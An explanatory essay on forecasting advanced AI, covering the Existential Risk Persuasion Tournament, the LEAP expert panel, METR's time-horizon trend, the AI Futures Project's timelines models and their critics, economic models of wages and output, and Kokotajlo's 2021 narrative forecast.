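The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to learn what people would believe after months of argument, rather than collecting their first thoughts as surveys do. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

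Participants forecast in four stages and discussed the questions in teams. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. The second reward encouraged participants to share what they knew, which an ordinary contest discourages.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did not reach shared estimates, although the organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce them. For the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, about eight times as high. The median for the 15 general experts on existential risk was 4.75%. The medians are uncertain because there were so few experts.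 The 95% interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10% and slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

These figures are much lower than those from AI Impacts, but they are for a narrower question. Tournament participants were asked about extinction by a fixed date, while AI Impacts included permanent disempowerment and, in its general question, set no date.

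Discussion may have changed so little because participants started from such different estimates. Suppose a superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% and an expert who puts it at 3% hear a new argument, and both agree that it should double the odds. The superforecaster moves to 0.76% and the expert to 5.8%. Both updates are reasonable, but the expert's estimate is still about eight times as high. The gap would close only if they disagreed about the strength of the argument or one of them started from a different reference class.

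Nothing that happened during the tournament could have refuted either side's starting point. Each side also had a respectable reason to discount the other. Many experts on extinction entered the field because they already thought it was likely, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars, most of them questions that closed within a year. Similar disagreements arise outside the tournament. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

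By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems later achieved on three tests.

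| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters were surprised more often and more severely. Three such surprises on one subject suggest that the same mistake was behind them all, though one alone would show little. The forecasters probably assumed that language models would improve more slowly than they did.

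### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that asks the same people new questions in successive waves. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because its membership stays largely the same, shifts in the answers are more likely to come from people changing their minds than from different people replying.

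The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest AGI forecasts, from LEAP's eighth wave in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Respondents estimated how likely it is that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, in which year they will agree.

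The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. It would be easy to report that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but that drops the condition. The experts' conditional forecasts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, so the unconditional chances are roughly:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
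- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying the medians of two questions only approximates what a typical expert believes.)

Researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2042, sooner than LEAP's respondents expected AGI. Yet high-level machine intelligence is in most respects harder to achieve, because it also covers physical tasks and must be cheaper than human labour. Part of the reason may be that LEAP requires a commercial product and the agreement of a panel, while AI Impacts asks only about feasibility. But LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, so the difference may simply reflect who was asked.

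Forecasts on public websites are earlier still. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the median year for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In late July 2026, the site listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. Metaculus settles these questions based on whether a system passes certain tests, which could happen long before AI outperforms good professionals in every office job. Its forecasters are also volunteers, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to take part.

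Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think the shift is a stronger signal because it appears independently in each. But the people who use these methods read the same news about the same AI systems, and often read each other's forecasts. Their agreement shows that recent progress surprised many kinds of forecaster, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than it seems.

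LEAP panellists also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance that it will be at level 9 and an 11% chance that it will be at level 10.

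The top two levels together also have a 35% chance, although the same experts' forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both forecasts can be right if AI transforms society without meeting the strict definition of AGI. Or many panellists may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

According to Portfolio, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. The public's median forecast is 10%.

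### Forecasts that progress has already overtaken

Some LEAP forecasts quickly went out of date. In its fourth wave, experts predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

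In the eighth wave, panellists forecast AI's *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is METR's estimate of the length of software task AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

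The same experts gave a 50% chance that the time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, an increase of only about 2.6-fold from 3.1 hours. The superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, so on this question they predicted faster progress than the experts, whereas in 2022 they had predicted slower progress.

Because the errors all run in one direction, moving the dates earlier would be a reasonable correction for forecasts of test scores. The same correction is much riskier for forecasts of jobs or growth, which also depend on how fast employers adopt AI.

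Panellists have changed their minds less than these surprises might suggest. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who placed AI on Silver's scale in both the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute and others have looked for ways to connect such short-term results to the distant future. To build a *conditional tree*, forecasters start from a long-term question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and look for near-term events that would most change the answer. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can find such events, calls them cruxes. A candidate crux for whether the United States will enter a recession within two years is whether investment in AI data centres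 will stop growing within six months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a real example. In a pilot study, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI will soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, the estimate rose to 18%. (The AI forecasting experts in the study already gave 20% without that condition.)

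To see how much this crux would tell a forecaster, suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI will outperform researchers in this way. For her probabilities to be consistent, the chance of very fast progress if AI does *not* do so must be:

(0.08 − 0.3 × 0.18) / 0.7 = 0.037

So her estimate will rise by 10 percentage points if the event happens and fall by about 4 if it does not. The average size of the change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 6 points. A more dramatic event might raise her estimate to 60% but have only a 1% chance of happening, in which case the average is about 1 point. A useful crux has to be both informative and reasonably uncertain, which rules out many of the spectacular warning signs people think of first.

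The forecaster repeats this step to build a full tree. On the branch where AI outperforms researchers, the forecaster asks what would most change the 18%, perhaps whether a shortage of computing power holds back the additional research. Each branch ends in a probability for the long-term question, and the forecaster moves along the branches as events unfold.

Conditional trees can show where two people disagree and whether near-term events could help resolve the disagreement. If both expect very fast progress once AI outperforms researchers, but only one expects AI to reach that point, events will soon provide evidence for one view over the other. If they agree about every event until 2030 and differ only over what very capable AI would do afterwards, no near-term event will help.

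As with Scoblic and Tetlock's method, forecasters cannot use short-term results to check the links to the long-term question, so even a well-made tree can lead them to the wrong answer.

### Predicting what others will say

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting another skilled group's forecast. This gives them a reason to think carefully, unless they know something the others do not. If an engineer believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% but expects the other group to say 3%, she does best by writing 3%. The method can show that a participant understands what informed people think, and it can identify someone who has missed a widely known argument, but it cannot show that the informed view is right.

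Predictions of this kind are also easy to misread. In the first wave of LEAP, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been "rapid", and the resulting figure was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but revised its report after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

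The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that progress will be rapid. One panellist may be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another may think there is a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, though the first sees almost no chance of rapid progress. LEAP's AGI question avoids this problem because panellists estimate the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree.

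Agreement can also arise without any new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question on extinction. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Developers train these models on much of the same text, some of which probably discusses earlier estimates. The models' combined answers may therefore contain little more information than one model's answer, yet a scoring rule that rewards agreement would rate the models above the human experts.

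### Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over?

The tournament's results give a rough idea of how much short-term accuracy could matter. If the three AI tests were independent, the experts' probability for all three results would be 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435, or 2.3%, and the superforecasters' would be 0.13%. The results would then favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But the tests were not independent, since the same improvements in language models raised all three scores. The result on QuALITY alone favours the experts by about 2 to 1.

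Suppose an official trusted both groups equally and averaged their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, to get 1.7%. Favoring the group with the higher estimate by 2 to 1 raises the average to about 2.2%, and favoring it by 17 to 1 raises it to about 2.9%. Even this modest change assumes that the group that was more accurate about test scores is also more accurate about extinction, which is doubtful because a person can foresee rapid progress and still believe that developers will keep AI under control. The two groups performed equally well across all 38 questions, so their overall record gives no reason to prefer either.

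Short-term accuracy is relevant to the early steps in the chain from capability to consequence. Someone who repeatedly expects too little from AI systems has probably also placed AGI too late, so plans that rely on a late date are worth rechecking. Forecasts of what follows from those capabilities need their own track record. LEAP's forecast about working hours will provide a small part of that record in 2030, when researchers can check whether the people who best predicted test scores also best predicted how much other people use AI.

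Some of the panel's newer questions are more directly about AI's dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. They also forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance of a smaller disaster involving AI. People who forecast the smaller harms well would deserve somewhat more trust about the larger ones, although a forecaster can understand fraud and accidents well without knowing whether AI could kill hundreds of millions of people.

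## Quantitative models of AI's course and effects

An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% may struggle to explain why it is not 1% or 10%. Modellers, by contrast, have to write their assumptions down as equations and numbers, so anyone can change an assumption and see how much it affects the result. But the resulting curve looks like a prediction, even when the modellers only wanted to show what their assumptions imply.

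### The Limits to Growth

In 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, scientists and officials, asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how long the world economy could keep growing. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues built a computer model called World3 and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model tracks population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

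World3 consists mostly of feedback loops. Factories produce goods, people invest part of the output in more factories, and output grows again. Other loops work against growth. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, and once the best ores are gone, mining the rest takes capital that could have built factories. Many of these effects are delayed, so the simulated economy can grow far beyond a sustainable size before anything slows it down.

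In the "standard run", people keep behaving much as they did before 1970. Resources become too expensive to extract, and industry, food production and population all fall during the 21st century. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution then caused a collapse. In other runs, people limit births and investment early enough for the world to stabilise. The team did not assign probabilities to the runs and wrote that the graphs showed the system's tendencies, not its state in particular years.

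Readers found dates in the book anyway. One table gave known oil reserves a life of 31 years at constant consumption. If consumption grows by 3.9% a year, the same reserves last:

ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039 = 20 years

This projection held only if nobody found more oil. In the same table, reserves five times as large would last 50 years. Critics later cited the projection as a failed prediction that the world would run out of oil by 1992.

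Researchers at the University of Sussex made a better objection in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that small, steady annual improvements in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the projected collapse indefinitely. The collapse therefore depended heavily on an assumption about innovation that the MIT team had little data to support.

Two later studies compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run better than runs with more technology or early stabilisation. Gaya Herrington used newer data in 2021 and found the closest matches with the run that doubles resources and one that assumes rapid technical progress. Of these two, only the run with doubled resources ends in a steep collapse. Both studies are weak evidence about the model's main result, because most of the runs show continued growth until about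 2020 and diverge only afterwards. An ordinary trend line drawn in 1970 might have matched the early decades equally well.

### Extending a trend line

A trend line can be drawn without a theory of why a quantity grows. The best-known one in AI is METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are steps that take a software developer a second, and the longest are research problems that take experts eight hours. METR then fits a curve to an AI system's success rates and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, a lower threshold than the 80% in LEAP's question.

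For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's value was about 12 hours. To find out when AI might complete a working month of 167 hours, a forecaster first counts the doublings:

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave different doubling times for different periods.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
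|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

The dates are 13 months apart although they come from the same measurements. Errors in the starting point matter less. If the true value in February was six hours, each date moves back by one doubling time, which is three to six and a half months.

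It is hard to say which period to extrapolate from. The longest has the most data, but progress has clearly sped up since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies have been devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share cannot keep growing that fast once it is large.

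METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not confirm a value of 167 hours even if an AI system reached it. Some forecasters estimate the time horizon indirectly. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on a general index of AI capability correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of that index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. But the rule is based on models that METR could measure, so Todd's figure is an extrapolation.

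Naam prefers data on the work that employees of AI companies actually give to AI. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks. He estimates that the horizon forecasters infer from the capability index is 33 times the OpenAI figure.

A gap of that size is five doublings, which shifts the date by only about 22 months at 131 days per doubling, if both horizons grow at the same rate. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. But four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress.

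AI may not have a single time horizon to extrapolate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a time horizon of years or even decades at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but hours or days at 90% reliability. According to Second Thoughts, many readers took METR's original trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. But METR had measured only software and research tasks with clear success criteria, and most jobs involve a good deal of other work.

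### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend may also break because AI takes over part of the research behind it. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model's main quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A new algorithm that achieves the same result with half the calculation doubles effective compute.

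Davidson first estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive work, with a central guess of 10³⁶ calculations using 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of that work, weighted by its economic value, would need about 10,000 times less compute. He then simulated investment, chip design and software research year by year. As AI automates more tasks in the simulation, the economy grows, companies invest more and research goes faster.

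Davidson's model assumes that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do 100% of cognitive work as to do 20%. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, crossing that gap would take four years. With the feedback included, Davidson's median for this takeoff was about three years. His central run reached full automation around 2040, later than many forecasters expect today. The three-year estimate depends mainly on the size of the assumed gap, and nobody has measured how much more computing power the hardest tasks need than the easier ones.

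After full automation, the course of events depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed number of chips, and software efficiency doubles *r* times whenever the total research done doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

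If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take 12 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. Davidson's best guess was slightly above 1, and published estimates for particular kinds of software fall both above and below 1. A model can therefore produce either an explosion or a slowdown using a value of *r* consistent with the evidence.

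### The first AI Futures model and its critics

The AI Futures Project released a timelines model in April 2025 together with its scenario *AI 2027*. The model simulated the arrival of a "superhuman coder", partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. Many simulations assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal objected, among other things, that the model's accelerating curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

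| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |

On the accelerating curve, starting with AI that is 60 times worse delays the forecast date by only five months. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on the measured abilities of current systems. Titotal also objected that the model's equation for how much AI was already speeding up research fitted the recent past poorly, and that the curve in a graph the group had used publicly did not come from the model.

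Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted several of the criticisms and revised it. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that someone who can complete a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one. He also thought a rough model is still useful because people have to act on some view of the timing. His argument about skills makes the curve plausible, but it does not justify choosing 10% over 3%, which has a large effect on the predicted date.

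The April model's results also depended on whose judgements went into it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In December 2025 the project replaced the model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. One author conceded in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that the group had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

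The new model simulates three stages in which AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, and then improves itself with little human help. The first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

Newspapers reported the new model as a delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a revised "doom timeline" with superintelligence in 2034. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that his own forecast had already been later than 2027 when the scenario came out and was now only "a bit longer still". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, and that their medians were later. The median can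 be later than the mode because advanced AI could arrive decades after 2027 but could not arrive decades before it. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and each of the next 16 years has 5%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance does not reach 50% until 2033.

During 2026 the authors' median dates for the Automated Coder moved earlier.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
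|---|---|---|
| Around the new year | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came partly from data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted METR's new measurements and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

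### Coding uplift as an anchor

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways of setting the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this second method their favourite in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

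They also offer a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
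|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The present uplift has the largest effect, but the evidence about it is poor. The 1.04 comes from the bottom of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees exaggerate but argue that the trend still holds if they exaggerate by the same amount each time. That is correct for the doubling time, but the starting point would still be too high.

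The three anchors gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs and an AI system that is good at coding raises test scores, uplift and revenue together.

The forecasters still disagree. Kokotajlo gives an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070. These ranges include the authors' adjustments for whatever they think the model misses. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of them guesses that their biggest disagreement here is "a pure vibes-level difference" over whether progress in coding agents points to 2027 or later. The forecasts are also conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival will not count against the forecasts if a government or a company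 deliberately slows development.

### New evidence from inside the companies

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

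The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now thought this system would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

That is a large change to base mainly on one report, which outsiders cannot check properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR warns that the index behind its estimate covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the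 economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

OpenAI's data are also a reason for caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a similar measure later that month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, although many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The difference between the companies may be real. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

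The investigation also casts doubt on staff surveys as a source for the uplift anchor. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speed-up is then:

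1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) = 2.0

Speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold only doubles the company's pace, because the other 45% then takes up nine tenths of the time. If AI then learned to do that part too, the pace could rise sharply. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

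### Models of wages and output

The models so far end with AI that can do certain kinds of work, but economists have built others that start there and trace the effects on wages and output. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide all human work into tasks of differing complexity. In their model, machines can do more complex tasks as computing power grows, and wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, meaning machines of every kind.

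A simplified version with invented figures shows how the race works. There is one unit of labour, and output depends most on whichever tasks get the least work done on them. (Formally, output is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task.)

| Tasks that machines can do | Units of machines | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 8 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
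| 100% | 8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

When machines become able to do 80% of tasks but their number stays the same, output rises a little and the wage falls by almost half, because workers now compete with machines. If companies then build four times as many machines, the wage rises above its original level, because machines do the automated tasks in abundance and people are scarce in the remaining 20%. Once machines can do every task, output is at its highest, but the wage drops to what a machine would earn for the same work.

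Korinek and Suh's results depend on the same two assumptions. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation advances faster than investment. In two of their scenarios, machines can do every task after about 20 years in one and five in the other, so wages eventually collapse. These dates are assumptions, so neither scenario is evidence that full automation will come that soon. The model also treats a task as automated once machines can do it cheaply enough, but people may keep paying for human nurses, priests and athletes.

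GATE (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines an economic model of this kind with a model of AI development. In the model, investment buys chips and software research, which produce more capable AI. AI automates tasks and raises output, and some of that output becomes new investment. Users can change assumptions on a website, such as how much effective compute full automation would take.

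In the GATE model with Epoch's default settings, it would have been worth investing about $25 trillion in AI within a year, many times what companies were spending. This result comes mainly from the assumption that a planner chooses the investment knowing it will lead to full automation and an enormous rise in output. Real investors do not know this, and they could lose everything if AI stalled or a competitor took the profits, so the figure is a poor guide to what companies will spend.

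Daron Acemoglu reached a very different result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20%, by the share of those that companies could profitably automate within ten years, 23%, and by an average cost saving of 14.4%:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu's calculation gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. It includes no feedback from AI to research, and its inputs come from studies of the AI of the early 2020s. If companies could automate all the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.9%, which is still small compared with any of GATE's results. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will become able to do nearly all work. Acemoglu's calculation doesn't address that question, and GATE's users assume an answer to it before they run the model.

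### The chance that the model is wrong

Many modellers run a model many times with inputs drawn from ranges, as in the emissions projections, and report how often each result occurs. The resulting distribution covers only uncertainty about the inputs and assumes the equations are right, so it is not a full probability distribution for the future. Robust decision making also runs models many times, but to find where a policy fails.

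Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that some milestone will arrive by 2030. A user who trusts the equations at 70%, and would otherwise give the milestone a 30% chance, should conclude:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

The chance that the milestone will not have arrived by 2030 is then 28%, almost three times the model's estimate. The 70% has to come from the model's track record or from comparison with models built differently, not from a simulation. Models of advanced AI have almost no track record.

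Thomas Kwa of METR built a version of the AI Futures Model with only eight parameters. In February 2026, it gave a date of about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. Comparing the two models is somewhat informative, but they could easily share a mistake because Kwa's is based on the other.

A surprise should also reduce trust in the equations. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to progress accelerating as it appears to have done by November 2026. Suppose a user had 70% trust in a model that gave this result a 4% chance, and thought it had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. Once the acceleration is confirmed, trust in the model should fall to:

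0.7 × 0.04 / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.32

When progress speeds up, it is reasonable to move the model's dates earlier, but in this example the user should also widen the range of dates, because the equations did not predict the speedup. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential AI models as thoroughly as scientists test climate models, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with results as they come in. Such groups could have found the flaw in the accelerating curve before the April 2025 forecast reached a wide audience, rather than two months later, when a blogger found it.

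## Detailed narrative forecasts: AI 2027 and its relatives

Some forecasters write the future out as a story, with dates and numbers, because a timelines model can give a date for the automation of coding but leaves out what a president, a safety team or a rival government would do then. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, the predictive scenario that the AI Futures Project published alongside its first timelines model. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had used the method once before, long enough ago that people can now check most of what he wrote.

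### A story written forwards

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on stories about AI's future. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most authors pick an ending and arrange the story to reach it. A writer who works forwards has to ask at each step what companies, governments and researchers would do next, given only what they would know at that point.

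The drawback is that mistakes about earlier years carry over into later ones. Kokotajlo guessed that developers would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He therefore predicted that AI assistants in 2026 would also play video games with their users. Developers instead trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research, so both the guess and the prediction based on it were wrong.

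Kokotajlo admitted that he sometimes wrote down something implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and wrote that anyone who later held this against him should produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021.

### How the 2021 story turned out

The world diverged from Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story less than he expected. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The story describes developments that few people were predicting in 2021. In it, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model and earn enough to cover the cost. The United States and China fight over chips, though the story has this happening in 2024 instead of 2022, when it really did. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than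 about letting them work longer before they answer, and in 2026 useful AI assistants arrive.

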